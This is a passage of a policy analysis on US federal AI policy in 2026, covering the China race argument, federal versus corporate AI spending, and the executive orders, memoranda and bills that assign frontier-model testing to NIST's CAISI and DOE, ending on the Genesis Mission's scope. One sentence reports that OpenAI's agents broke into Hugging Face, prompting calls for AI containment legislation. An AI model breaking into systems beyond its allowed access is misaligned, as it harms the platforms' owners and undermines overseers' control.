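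The best recent evidence about China's progress comes from a joint report that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) released in November. The investigators found that businesses across the American economy already use Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as capable as the best. The committee chairmen compared them to equipment from the Chinese firm Huawei, which small American carriers kept buying after Congress warned against it. Taxpayers later paid billions of dollars to remove it.

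But the investigators found that much of China's apparent progress comes from capabilities extracted from American models. If so, a federal programme to push the frontier forward would also give Chinese developers better models to copy. This finding supports spending on security, and the committee recommended stronger defences and penalties for illicit extraction.

The two countries may also be running different races. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing on other kinds of progress, partly because of constraints on their industry and partly because of Beijing's priorities. Defenders of the race framing can reply that China's aims do not matter, because cheap models that spread everywhere could make other countries dependent on China even if those models never lead in ability.

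This is a reasonable answer, but it changes what the government should buy. The House committee found that the United States lacks an open-weight alternative at a competitive price, and it called for one. Companies have a weak incentive to give away their best models, so public money might make a difference. NSF's support for the Allen Institute's open models is a small example. The same argument doesn't apply to closed frontier models, where American companies lead and are spending heavily to stay ahead.

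The argument is politically useful whatever its flaws. At a congressional hearing in June 2026, both parties supported keeping the American lead in AI (Quaggin, 2026, *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*). An agency can use that support to get lawmakers to listen, but it then needs a different argument for funding its laboratories rather than a company or another agency.

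### The Manhattan Project analogy

On the day the USCC published its proposal, the journalist behind The Obsolete Newsletter accused the commission of using "threadbare evidence" to call for a militarised race. The criticism is fair when applied to the recommendation itself, which is a few sentences long and contains no estimate of cost or of how close China was to AGI.

Schmidt, who had chaired the 2021 commission, raised a different objection in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), written with Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang. They warned that a Manhattan Project for AI would assume that rivals would do nothing while the United States gained a permanent advantage. They thought China was more likely to sabotage the project or respond in some other dangerous way, and that a public race could make the United States less safe even if it was winning.

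The Manhattan Project is also a poor precedent for the proposal. In 1942 the government was the only possible customer for atomic bombs, whereas AI companies already have products, customers and investors. A test in the desert would show whether the bomb design worked, but AGI has no agreed test, so officials could not easily tell when the programme had succeeded or should stop. The wartime project was also secret, and nobody could keep a modern equivalent secret after Congress had debated its budget.

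Kuiken in effect replies that critics take the comparison too literally. He also cited the Apollo programme and wanted the United States to be the "first mover" through contracts with companies. The original Manhattan Project relied on contractors too, with DuPont building the plutonium reactors and other industrial firms running the uranium plants. The analogy is therefore a better guide to organising the work than it looks, but it does not explain why companies already building the technology need the contracts.

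President Trump used the same comparison when he created the Genesis Mission, but he applied it to AI for science, which suits the laboratories better. The USCC has turned to China's supply chain. Its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has chapters on how China exploits data and is trying to control AI "from wafer to weights". The report's 30 recommendations focus on AI, chips and data security, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026).

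### Public and private scale

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or somewhat over $30 billion in today's money. Early in 2026, four companies expected to spend around twenty times that on buildings and equipment in a single year.

| | Federal government | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Money | About $3 billion a year for civilian AI research in the mid-2020s | More than $600 billion in capital spending planned for 2026 by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft |
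| Power used by the largest machine or site | About 30 megawatts (El Capitan at Livermore) | Close to 1,000 megawatts |

These figures are not strictly comparable. Most of the companies' spending pays for data centres that serve customers, while much of the federal money pays for researchers. The federal figure also leaves out defence research. Electricity is only a rough guide to computing power, and El Capitan was designed for precise simulations of nuclear weapons. DOE has announced larger AI machines since then, with companies sharing the cost.

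The gap is too large for these adjustments to close. Even if only a twentieth of the companies' capital spending went on computers for research, that would be about $30 billion, which is ten times the federal figure and roughly what the NSCAI wanted the government to be spending by now. American governments spend less than 0.9% of GDP on research and development of every kind, according to Fieldhouse's *Federal R&D funding boosts productivity for the whole economy*. That is under $300 billion a year, about half of what the four companies planned to spend.

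The government therefore cannot lead in general-purpose models by outspending companies, at least not with anything like a normal science budget. The $500 million an agency might request to train a general model is less than companies spend in a day. The government could still lead in other ways, such as choosing which scientific problems deserve attention or setting security standards that companies have to meet.

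The same $500 million could transform a field in which companies spend almost nothing. Large private investment is a good objection only to a federal programme that duplicates it. Agencies should therefore have to identify the gap a programme would fill before they ask for the money.

### Work that companies will not or may not do

The clearest gap is legal. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapon design is secret no matter who produces it. Only people with the right clearance can compare a model's answers with real designs, and most of them work for the government or its laboratories. To find out whether a commercial model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, the country therefore needs public employees or contractors.

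The government could instead give security clearances to some of the companies' own staff. This would help, but it would put secrets in more hands and leave companies judging their own products. A stronger objection to this argument is that it can justify a testing programme but not much else, because a team of weapons scientists who test models is cheap compared with a supercomputer.

Firms also avoid some research that they could legally do, because they cannot keep enough of the benefit. If a company discovers a general principle, its competitors may use it for free. Spending figures suggest that this affects what firms fund. *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) reports that American businesses spent an average of 0.97% of GDP on development over the postwar period, but only 0.14% on basic research. Governments spent less in total but more on basic research, at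 0.23% of GDP.

The NSCAI applied this reasoning to AI. It cited a 2020 analysis of research papers that found that companies' basic research was narrower than the field as a whole and focused heavily on deep learning. Elite universities that worked closely with industry had narrowed their research similarly. The commission wanted public money to sustain research on other approaches.

Part of this argument has held up poorly. Deep learning, which the commission thought was crowding out other approaches, produced most of the advances that followed. Companies also paid for much of the basic research, including Google's 2017 invention of the transformer, the design behind modern language models. A defender of the commission could reply that funding a wide range of research is insurance against the leading approach failing, and was worthwhile even though that approach succeeded. Still, the commission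 had assumed that commercial priorities would steer the field away from the most important work, and for several years they mostly did not.

The kinds of research that companies will not fund also change over time. In 2019 few would have paid for large models of protein structure or automated chemistry, and several now do. Fieldhouse notes that the Trump administration proposed to cut NASA technology programmes that it considered "better suited to private sector research and development". An agency that justifies its funding by pointing to work companies will not do should expect its own programmes to be judged the same way, and should check every year or two whether companies are still leaving that work undone.

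### Assets that only the state holds

Gil's case for the Genesis Mission avoids some of this difficulty, because companies cannot easily reproduce what DOE owns. Gil argues that AI for science needs good data and experiments, that the laboratories have instruments and records nobody else has, and that the public will lose much of their value unless someone pays to connect them to AI. The records include the results of more than a thousand American nuclear tests.

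AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes, is probably the best example of what such assets can do. DeepMind trained it on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that began at Brookhaven National Laboratory in 1971. Researchers had spent decades working out the structures in the archive, many of which they solved with X-ray machines at DOE laboratories. No company would have paid for that archive in the hope that it would one day be useful for AI.

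But AlphaFold also shows the limits of the argument, because a company built the model using an archive the public had built. DOE could do the same by cleaning up its data, publishing what it can, and running more experiments, while leaving the models to others. Even for work with secret data, the government does not need to train its own general model, because a laboratory can bring in a commercial one, as Los Alamos did with OpenAI's.

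The laboratories' supporters have two answers to this. The first is that a supplier the laboratory depends on may raise the price, withdraw the model or refuse some military uses. The second is that scientists often need a specialised model of, say, a plasma or an alloy. The second answer is stronger because no company sells such models. The first is at least as good a reason to add a second supplier, or to use an open model that the laboratory can run itself, as it is to build a new federal model.

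Old data may also be less useful than hoped, because scientists rarely collected them with AI training in mind and often used incompatible formats. Making them usable is dull work that brings researchers little credit, so it tends not to happen unless a sponsor pays for it specifically.

### The industrial base

The government can also support an industry by buying from it early. In 1962 it bought practically every integrated circuit that American firms made, mostly for missiles and the Apollo programme. By 1968 the average price had dropped from about $50 to under $3, and private customers were buying most of the output. The NSCAI hoped that federal agencies could do something similar for AI, as "both a funder and consumer of technology".

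Belenzon and Cioaca (2025), in *Guaranteed Demand and Corporate R&D*, tested how this works across the whole government. They matched $4.2 trillion of federal contracts to publicly traded companies. Firms that won research contracts then invested more in their own scientific research. The economists argue that this is because a research contract often carries an unwritten promise. A firm that shows it can develop a product has a good chance of getting the production order without competition.

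That promise has weakened. Belenzon and Cioaca's *Guaranteed Markets and Corporate Scientific Research*, an earlier version of the study, found that the effect shrank as the government increasingly separated research contracts from production contracts. An agency that wants to encourage private research should therefore be ready to buy the result. DOE came close to this in exascale computing by paying for companies' research and then buying machines.

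The government is a much smaller customer for AI than it was for early chips. A company with hundreds of millions of users will not redesign its main product for a few laboratories. The state has more influence over products with few other buyers, such as systems for classified networks. Hardware for scientific computing may be becoming another such product. Weapons simulations need high-precision arithmetic, which AI mostly does not, and some recent AI chips do far less of it than their predecessors. If the laboratories stopped ordering suitable machines, manufacturers might eventually stop making them.

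AI companies need chips, electricity and skilled people, and the government may have to act if shortages threaten security. The AI Action Plan devotes one of its three main parts to these needs, proposing a stronger grid, more chip factories and training for electricians and other tradespeople.

Public money can at least influence where companies build. The USCC's 2024 report describes how the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC expanded its planned American investment by more than 60%, to $65 billion, after it received a $6.6 billion federal grant. The grant may not have caused the whole expansion, since TSMC also had large American customers to please and the threat of war to consider. The Commerce Department handles these grants, so the example offers little support for funding DOE's laboratories.

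The USCC's proposed DX rating would have been cheap but would not have increased supply. A priority rating moves an order to the front of the queue. If there are too few transformers, an AI data centre gets one sooner and a hospital or factory waits longer. This may be acceptable in a short emergency, but a race to AGI could last for years.

Science agencies have the strongest case for public money where researchers are scarce. In 2019, 57% of new AI PhDs in North America went into industry, and grants to universities help train their successors. However, when laboratories, universities and companies compete for the same small group of people, a bigger federal budget may raise salaries faster than it produces researchers. Fellowships and training avoid some of this problem by adding to the supply, though a new student takes about five years to finish a PhD.

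### Benefits that spill over

The last argument is that research helps people who did not pay for it. Firms ignore those benefits when they decide how much to spend, so the country gets too little research unless the government pays for more. Economists have good evidence for this in general, but the evidence is weaker for defence research and weaker still for a national laboratory's AI programme.

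Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat studied the largest experiment of this kind, the Second World War. The Office of Scientific Research and Development signed thousands of contracts with companies and universities, and spent ten to a hundred times what the government had previously invested in research. Gross and Sampat linked the contracts to patents and compared places and technologies that received a lot of this money with those that received little. The heavily funded clusters grew faster after the war, and the difference lasted until at least the 1970s. In later work on the Mansfield era, the two economists found that research declined where defence money disappeared.

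Expecting the same results from federal AI funding would be risky. Government research was tiny in 1940, many wartime fields were new, and the money reached universities and firms that had few other sources of funding. Federal AI money today goes to a field that already has more investment than any other.

*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019), a broader study, tests whether public research money replaces private money or attracts more of it. It uses data on 26 industries in 26 rich countries from 1987 to 2009 and on French firms from 1980 to 2015. A simple comparison would mislead, because governments may choose industries that are already growing or rescue ones that are failing. The economists therefore looked at changes in total defence research spending that followed wars, terrorist attacks and elections. They used the usual pattern of military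 spending, in which aerospace gets a lot and textiles very little, to predict how much of each change would reach each industry.

A 10% increase in government-funded research led firms to spend 5% to 6% more of their own money on research the following year. In American aerospace, about $3 billion of defence research in 2002 led to an estimated $1.9 billion in extra private research. Productivity also rose, but only slightly. Defence research rose by a third after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Moretti and colleagues estimate that this added 0.005 percentage points to annual productivity growth.

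The study's results support research contracts with companies better than they support the laboratories' own programmes. Its measure of public research covers only work that private firms carried out, and when the economists added public money for universities and government laboratories, they found no significant effect on private research. They also found that public research in one country raised private research in the same industry in others. That is good for the world, but it is a problem for anyone who justifies the same spending as a way to get ahead of a rival.

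Fieldhouse and Mertens found more encouraging results for non-defence research. They examined every major postwar change in research funding at the Defense Department, DOE, NASA, NIH and NSF, identified those that the state of the economy had not caused, and tracked productivity for up to 15 years after each one. An increase in non-defence funding that raised the government's stock of research by 1% eventually raised business productivity by about 0.2%, with the clearest effects after eight to 15 years. They estimate a return of 140% to 210% and credit non-defence research with at least a fifth of postwar growth in business productivity.

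Fieldhouse and Mertens found little evidence that defence research produces a lasting gain in productivity within 15 years. They suggest that this may be because the military pays mostly for development, because secrecy keeps its results from spreading, or because the benefits take longer than 15 years to appear. Their finding need not contradict the study of rich countries, which mainly measured how much firms spent on research a year later and found only a small gain in productivity. Fieldhouse and Mertens also found that firms spend more on research after defence funding rises, but that this increase reverses in the longer run.

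Their civilian results do not show what DOE's laboratories contribute, because most of the extra money in their data went to NASA and NIH. The results are also an average across all civilian research, so they support funding biology as much as funding AI. While promoting AI, the administration proposed a 2026 budget that would have cut NSF by more than half and NIH by nearly 40%. If Congress paid for AI research with such cuts, the country would gain only if that research produced a higher return than the work it replaced.

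The argument from unique assets is strongest for classified work, such as testing a model against real weapon designs, but the benefits of that work can hardly spread if outsiders aren't allowed to read the results. Open research on materials or fusion is much more likely to help other people, including people in China. The Genesis Mission includes both kinds of work, so DOE can reasonably argue from both unique assets and wider benefits for the programme as a whole, but it will usually have to choose one argument for any single project.

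## Choosing the legal instrument: statute, executive order or security memorandum

An agency needs a lawful assignment before it can take on new work. In the United States, this is usually an act of Congress, an executive order or a national security memorandum. Examining frontier AI for security risks has depended on all three. Congress laid some groundwork in 2020, President Biden assigned the task in an executive order in 2023 and a memorandum in 2024, and President Trump has since revoked both. Federal testing continued, mostly under older laws and annual appropriations.

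### Powers and limits

An executive order cannot create new powers. The Supreme Court enforced that limit in 1952, when it stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. No statute allowed the seizure.

Justice Department lawyers concluded in 2000 that a national security memorandum has the same legal force as an executive order, and that both stay in effect after a president leaves office until a successor changes or revokes them. In practice, they differ because the law requires the president to publish most executive orders, whereas a memorandum can be secret in whole or in part, which suits instructions to the military and the intelligence agencies.

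| | Act of Congress | Executive order | National security memorandum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create a new power | Yes | No | No |
| Direct existing powers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supply money | Yes, by appropriation | No | No |
| Bind companies | Yes | Only through existing law or contracts | Only through existing law or contracts |
| Outlast a president | Yes, until it expires or Congress repeals it | Yes, until a later president revokes it | Yes, until a later president revokes it |
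| Stay secret | Rarely | Rarely | Often in part |

Two stock phrases near the end of most orders state these limits. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), or Memorandum 11, uses both, requiring agencies to carry it out "consistent with applicable law and subject to the availability of appropriations".

Under the first phrase, an official whose instructions conflict with a statute has to follow the statute. The same part of Memorandum 11 preserves any authority that the law grants to a department or agency, so Trump could not use the memorandum to take away a function that Congress had given to NIST. The phrase does not make every order lawful, however. In 2018 a federal appeals court ruled against a Trump order that threatened to withhold grants from cities that limited their help with immigration enforcement, even though the order told officials to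 act consistently with the law. The judges would not let those words override the order's plain commands.

The phrase about appropriations matters more for science programmes. In Memorandum 11, Trump gave his advisers 90 days to draw up a plan for secure AI computing, which should include a test range for national-security uses of AI if Congress provided the money. The advisers could therefore deliver the plan on time and never build the range. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, raises the same problem with Executive Order 14409, Trump's June 2026 order on advanced AI and security. The Treasury had to set up a clearinghouse for AI-related cyber threats, but had not specifically requested money for it in the 2027 budget.

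A president's main leverage over AI companies comes from government contracts, so it doesn't extend to developers that have none. Memorandum 11 directs agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with suppliers that repeatedly act against its policies. Agency heads can grant waivers of up to a year. Agencies must also make sure, through contract clauses or other means, that no supplier can switch off or secretly alter an AI system that the armed forces depend on. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the memorandum's general principles to become contract requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026).

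Presidents can sometimes require companies to act rather than bargain with them. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber abilities. Such a demand must still rest on existing legal authority, and a company that doubts the authority exists can challenge the demand in court.

### What Congress provided in 2020

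The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defence authorization act, which Congress passed over Trump's veto. His objections had nothing to do with its AI provisions. The act gave NIST, NSF and DOE separate instructions:

- NIST was to help develop technical standards, alongside its measurement research and risk framework.
- NSF was to fund AI research and education, including a network of research institutes.
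- DOE was to run a research programme across the department to advance AI tools and make AI methods more reliable for its own missions.

The act also authorized money for each agency, rising by fiscal 2025 to about $94 million for NIST, $260 million for DOE and just over $1 billion for NSF.

When it passed the act, Congress was not thinking much about chatbots that might help make a weapon, and the act told no agency to examine companies' models before release. But measuring AI is a broad function. A NIST scientist who tests how well a model writes malicious software is doing measurement research, and DOE can fairly describe some of its testing as work on reliability. The act authorized funding only through fiscal 2025, but its instructions to NIST and DOE did not expire. Trump's Memorandum 11 also uses the act's definition of AI.

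### The order of 2023 and its revocation

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, was the first presidential order to make security testing of frontier models a substantial federal task. The Energy Secretary had 270 days to plan tools and testbeds for evaluating AI models, and was to build them as far as the law and available funding allowed. The tools had to detect at least those outputs that could pose nuclear, biological, chemical, infrastructure or energy-security threats. DOE also had to develop safeguards against these threats and open an office to coordinate AI work across its 17 laboratories.

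NIST's job was to write guidance on testing, including red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The order did not mention an AI Safety Institute, but two days later the Commerce Department announced one at NIST to help carry out the order. The institute is now called CAISI. Because the department had set it up by its own decision, revoking the order could not by itself abolish it.

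One part of the order did bind companies. Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry, to make developers report on very large training runs (above 10^26 computing operations) and share the results of their red-team tests. Developers did not have to hand over their models, but some critics still thought the reporting requirement stretched a law meant for wartime supplies.

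Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. The reporting requirement lapsed immediately, and a permanent version the Commerce Department had proposed in September 2024 never took effect. DOE was no longer under presidential orders to build testbeds, and NIST no longer had to produce the guidance Biden had requested.

Revocation did not undo work agencies had already finished. NIST's published guidance and the tools DOE's laboratories had built remained available. NIST's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI also survived, because NIST had made them under its own powers. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agreements gave NIST access to major new models before and after release but did not cover every frontier developer.

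Three days after revoking the order, Trump told his appointees to review everything done under it and undo whatever conflicted with his policy. They could have closed the testing centre, since no statute required NIST to have one, but in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept it, with a new name and a mission focused on security and competitiveness. The centre could rely on NIST's general powers over measurement and a share of NIST's appropriation. The weapons laboratories could likewise rely on the Atomic Energy Act and on money for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. NNSA continued working with Anthropic on ways to detect dangerous nuclear questions.

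### Memorandum 25 and Memorandum 11

DOE had a second presidential instruction, National Security Memorandum 25, which Biden had issued on 24 October 2024. According to AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, it applied mainly to the government. The memorandum divided the testing of frontier models among agencies. The centre at NIST became the main contact for companies willing to have their models tested. NNSA was to develop the ability to test models quickly for nuclear and radiological risks, and the NSA was to do the same for offensive hacking. A companion document limited how national-security agencies could use AI and banned some uses outright.

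Trump revoked Biden's main AI order in January 2025, but the revocation did not cover Memorandum 25. He ordered a review of all Biden's national security memoranda, and this one stayed formally in force for more than 16 months, during which his administration was still officially under Biden's instructions on testing.

On 5 June 2026, section 3(f) of Memorandum 11 rescinded and replaced "National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance", but not every duty in the earlier memorandum was replaced with a similar one.

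| Duty under Memorandum 25 | Treatment in Memorandum 11 | What the work rests on now |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's centre is the main contact for voluntary testing | No mention of NIST or the Commerce Department | Commerce Department direction, NIST's statutes and its appropriation |
| NNSA builds the capacity to test models for nuclear risks | No matching duty; DOE may join red-team exercises with willing companies | Atomic Energy Act and money for nonproliferation |
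| NSA builds the capacity to test models for offensive hacking | NSA helps write standard methods for testing AI in national-security work | The NSA's own powers and Executive Order 14409 |

Trump did not address the memorandum to the Secretary of Commerce. CAISI continued to test models, but it now relied on instructions from the Commerce Department for its role as the companies' main contact. Trump assigned DOE other work, telling the Energy Secretary to apply AI to national-security missions through the Genesis Mission and to take part in partnerships with companies to protect their most advanced technology from theft. Those partnerships can include joint security research and help with vetting staff. The memorandum also called for a classified annex within 90 days, so there may be testing duties that the public cannot see.

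Biden's memorandum assigned several agencies to find out what malicious users could do with commercial models. Trump's puts more emphasis on getting the best models to soldiers and intelligence officers quickly, from several suppliers, and on making sure those models work. Its opening section criticizes earlier administrations for having "imposed undue bureaucracy" and allowed dangerous dependence on single suppliers.

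The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the memorandum promises AI that is robust, controllable and subject to clear accountability. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, accuses Trump in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law. The memorandum does forbid unlawful surveillance and ideological bias, and it orders a new policy on the use of AI in national-security systems. But it cancelled the old guidance at once and allowed up to 90 days for the new policy, so in the meantime agencies had to work from general principles and whatever rules of their own they still had.

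### The bill to put CAISI into law

The House bill on CAISI has moved furthest. The 16 June text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would amend the 2020 act to establish the centre at NIST. CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers, run classified and unclassified evaluations, study foreign models and help NIST's laboratories with standards. The bill gives it no power to regulate.

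Much of this only confirms what the centre already does, but some of the bill's provisions require an act of Congress. CAISI could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal civil-service rules and pay them as much as the vice president. Companies' confidential information would be exempt from public-records requests, and no federal, state or local government could use it to regulate the company that supplied it. A company deciding whether to show the government its unreleased model may care more about that protection than about whether the centre is permanent.

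The bill would also allow, but not require, the Commerce Secretary to study whether to move the centre to another agency of the department or make it an agency in its own right. The Secretary could recommend new powers and funding, and would have to send the study to two committees of Congress within 30 days of finishing it. The study's terms do not include a move to DOE, the NSA or anywhere else outside the Commerce Department, so it would not settle the larger question of whether NIST is the right parent for security testing.

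The House Science Committee approved the bill 29 to 0 on 25 June 2026. Members added work on AI agents, on explaining how models reach their answers and on trends in AI systems that do AI research, but they could not agree on funding. The text authorizes $20 million a year, twice what Congress had made available for 2026. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsored the bill, called that insufficient and proposed $100 million. He then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre would need, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). He also withdrew a proposal to lift the limit on expert hires.

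Unanimous support in committee doesn't guarantee that a bill will become law. Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee* lists a similar bill that the same committee approved in 2024. That bill died when that Congress ended. The Office of Rep. Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, urged the House in a statement to act on the new bills before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The full House appears not to have voted on the CAISI bill by early December.

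Obernolte also worked with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, to draft a much broader framework that would put CAISI into law and override many state AI laws. The override would last three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It could attract companies' support, but it gives defenders of state regulation a reason to oppose a package that includes an otherwise uncontroversial testing centre.

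In July a narrower bill taken from the framework, the FRONTIER Act, proposed audits and transparency reports for frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). A month later Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a September committee session and for the bill to include language on containing AI systems, after OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

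### The bill to make testing compulsory at DOE

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would give the task to DOE and require developers to take part. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the bill on 29 September 2025. The Energy Secretary would have 90 days to start a programme of testing for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold Biden had used. Developers would have to supply their code, training data and model weights if asked. Nobody could release such a model without complying, and violators would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

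The bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that takes part and supplies what DOE requests can release its model even if the tests go badly. DOE would report the risks to the developer and, within 360 days of enactment, recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress. The programme would also have to prepare options for dealing with superintelligence, including nationalization. The bill is therefore mainly a way for the government to gather evidence, with very large fines for developers that withhold it.

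It authorizes no money, although testing every large model would take specialised staff, secure computers and much of the weapons scientists' time. It also sets the computing threshold in law. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to pass a resolution approving it. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, DOE would have to wait for Congress before it could demand access to them. The House bill is better on this point because it lets CAISI write and update its own definition of a frontier system.

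The Senate bill had not received a vote a year after its introduction. Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for one in September 2026, writing that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson planned no action on AI before a recess that would last past the November election. Johnson warned against smothering American innovation, and Trump dismissed talk of AI taking over the world as a hoax. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate, so the support of two senators from different parties is only a start.

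Interest in Congress has grown since then. In October, a bipartisan group of senators proposed new reporting requirements for the Defense Department's large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). In November, 26 House members, including seven Republicans, formed a caucus on AI safety, and they plan to push for bipartisan legislation (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*).

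### The missing law for the Genesis Mission

Congress does not appear to have passed a law dedicated to the Genesis Mission. DOE runs it under Executive Order 14363, using the department's general research powers, including those in the 2020 act.

Congress had considered something similar before Trump returned to office. The *Department of Energy AI Act* (AGORA, 2024) would have created a central DOE programme to build AI models, datasets and computing systems for science and national security, required DOE to evaluate the risks of AI, and authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years. The U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* justified this partly by citing the more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers at the national laboratories. The House Science Committee approved a version in September 2024 (Axios, *House Science advances two AI bills*, 2024), but neither chamber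 passed it before the Congress ended.

That bill would have given DOE a stated purpose, a spending ceiling and an end date. Without them, people who disagree about the Genesis Mission have no agreed figure for how large a programme Congress had in mind. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) describes how in November 2026 Darío Gil, the programme's chief, had to answer reports that his office was diverting research money to the mission.

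### Speed against consent

Part of the case for acting by order is that it is faster. Since the House committee first approved a testing centre in September 2024, presidents have issued two memoranda and an executive order that assign work on frontier AI and security, while Congress has passed neither version of the CAISI bill. Most of the deadlines in Memorandum 11 were 90 or 120 days. An official who believed in 2024 that models might soon help people break into power stations could not responsibly have waited for Congress.

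Orders are also easier to correct, because a president can change a bad instruction quickly. When Congress passed the 2020 act, it did not foresee what frontier models would be able to do six years later, and it will probably miss something if it writes an act now. Secrecy is sometimes an advantage too, because publishing exactly which weapons knowledge testers look for could help someone who wants to build a weapon.

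But the same ease of revision lets a new president drop good instructions. Testing requires people with rare skills, and few will leave a well-paid job for an office that may not exist after the next election. Companies also worry about who will hold their secrets in four years. MeriTalk reported that Obernolte wanted a statute to make CAISI's work permanent, noting that the centre had survived one change of administration with a different name and mission.

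CAISI's survival supports both sides. It suggests that a useful office can last without its own statute, but CAISI lasted because a Commerce Secretary chose to keep it. A statute would make the centre much harder to close, though it would not guarantee funding. The bills are also less permanent than their supporters' language implies. The House text would end the centre's legal basis after five years, and the Senate programme would expire after seven. Those expiry dates are sensible for such a young field because they force Congress to review the results.

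Making a company surrender its model weights is a serious use of state power, and elected representatives should have to vote for it in public. A new statute would also be legally safer than stretching an old emergency law to allow it. Voluntary testing raises fewer objections, but the Congressional Research Service warns that it leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part. As long as they all agree, an executive order, an appropriation and a set of contracts can keep most of the work going. If one refuses, the president has only the powers that existing law provides, unless Congress creates new ones.

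## Setting the scope of a research programme: the Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission gets its scope from an executive order, a list of national challenges that officials have already rewritten once, and the projects that the Department of Energy (DOE) has chosen to fund. No statute limits that scope. The order and the list are both very broad, and DOE narrowed the scope mostly when it had to choose among applicants.

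### The unfunded forerunner

In 2024, under President Biden, DOE proposed a similar programme called Frontiers in AI for Science, Security and Technology (FASST). The laboratories would prepare their data for AI, build much larger AI computers, train and test frontier-class models, and apply them to science, energy and security. DOE also hoped to learn enough to judge the risks of AI without relying on companies. The Department of Energy AI Act would have authorized the money, but Congress did not pass it before its term ended. FASST "never got beyond the planning stage", according to *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* by IFP, a Washington think tank.

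The Genesis Mission again covered data, computing, scientific models and applications, and it included some awards that had already been planned. Zhang (2025) reported in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* that DOE's first Genesis awards, in December 2025, appeared to mix new projects with older ones, since DOE had first opened some of them in 2024. The awards supported a consortium at Argonne that builds AI models for several sciences. They also supported the American Science Cloud, through which four laboratories will share models and data with other researchers.

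The Genesis order leaves out two parts of FASST. It calls for scientific models but not frontier-class general ones, and it gives DOE no role in testing companies' models for danger.

### Who leads, and what the Platform contains

Executive Order 14363 divides leadership of the Genesis Mission between DOE and the White House. The Energy Secretary carries out the mission within DOE and may appoint a senior official to run it day to day, a role given to Darío Gil. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, provides "general leadership" and coordinates other agencies through the National Science and Technology Council, a White House body for research policy. McKenzie's *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* (2025) described DOE as the leader and Kratsios as a coordinator. By July 2026, the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than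 $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) was calling the effort "led by the White House".

The difference matters when agencies disagree, because Gil can direct DOE's programmes but not NIH's. Kratsios can bring both agencies to a meeting, but each has its own statutes and budget, and the order limits agencies' participation to ways that fit their missions.

DOE's main task is to build and run the American Science and Security Platform. The White House listed the platform's six components in its executive order. The examples in this table come from DOE's plans and from work already under way.

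| Component | What it provides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Supercomputers and secure cloud services for simulations and for training and running models | Frontier at Oak Ridge, which researchers use with veterans' health records |
| AI frameworks | Software for agents that explore designs, judge results and automate routine work | Agents that propose and test ways to purify plutonium |
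| Computational tools | Predictive models, simulations and design software | A computer model of a power grid |
| Foundation models | Large models trained on the data of a scientific field | A model of nuclear waste processing |
| Datasets | Controlled access to public, private and computer-generated data | Digitised records of old nuclear experiments |
| Experimental tools | Laboratories and production equipment that AI can help direct | An automated platform for studying microbes |

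The Secretary must provide everything under the six headings "to the maximum extent practicable". Almost any modern research laboratory does work that would fit under one of them, so the Platform's definition excludes very little.

The choice of challenges does not limit the programme's scope, because the order sets a minimum number but no maximum. The Secretary proposes at least 20, covering advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum science and microelectronics. Kratsios then reviews the proposals and works with other agencies to expand the list, so this first review can only make it longer. The Secretary updates the list every year to reflect progress and new needs.

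### The 26 challenges of February 2026

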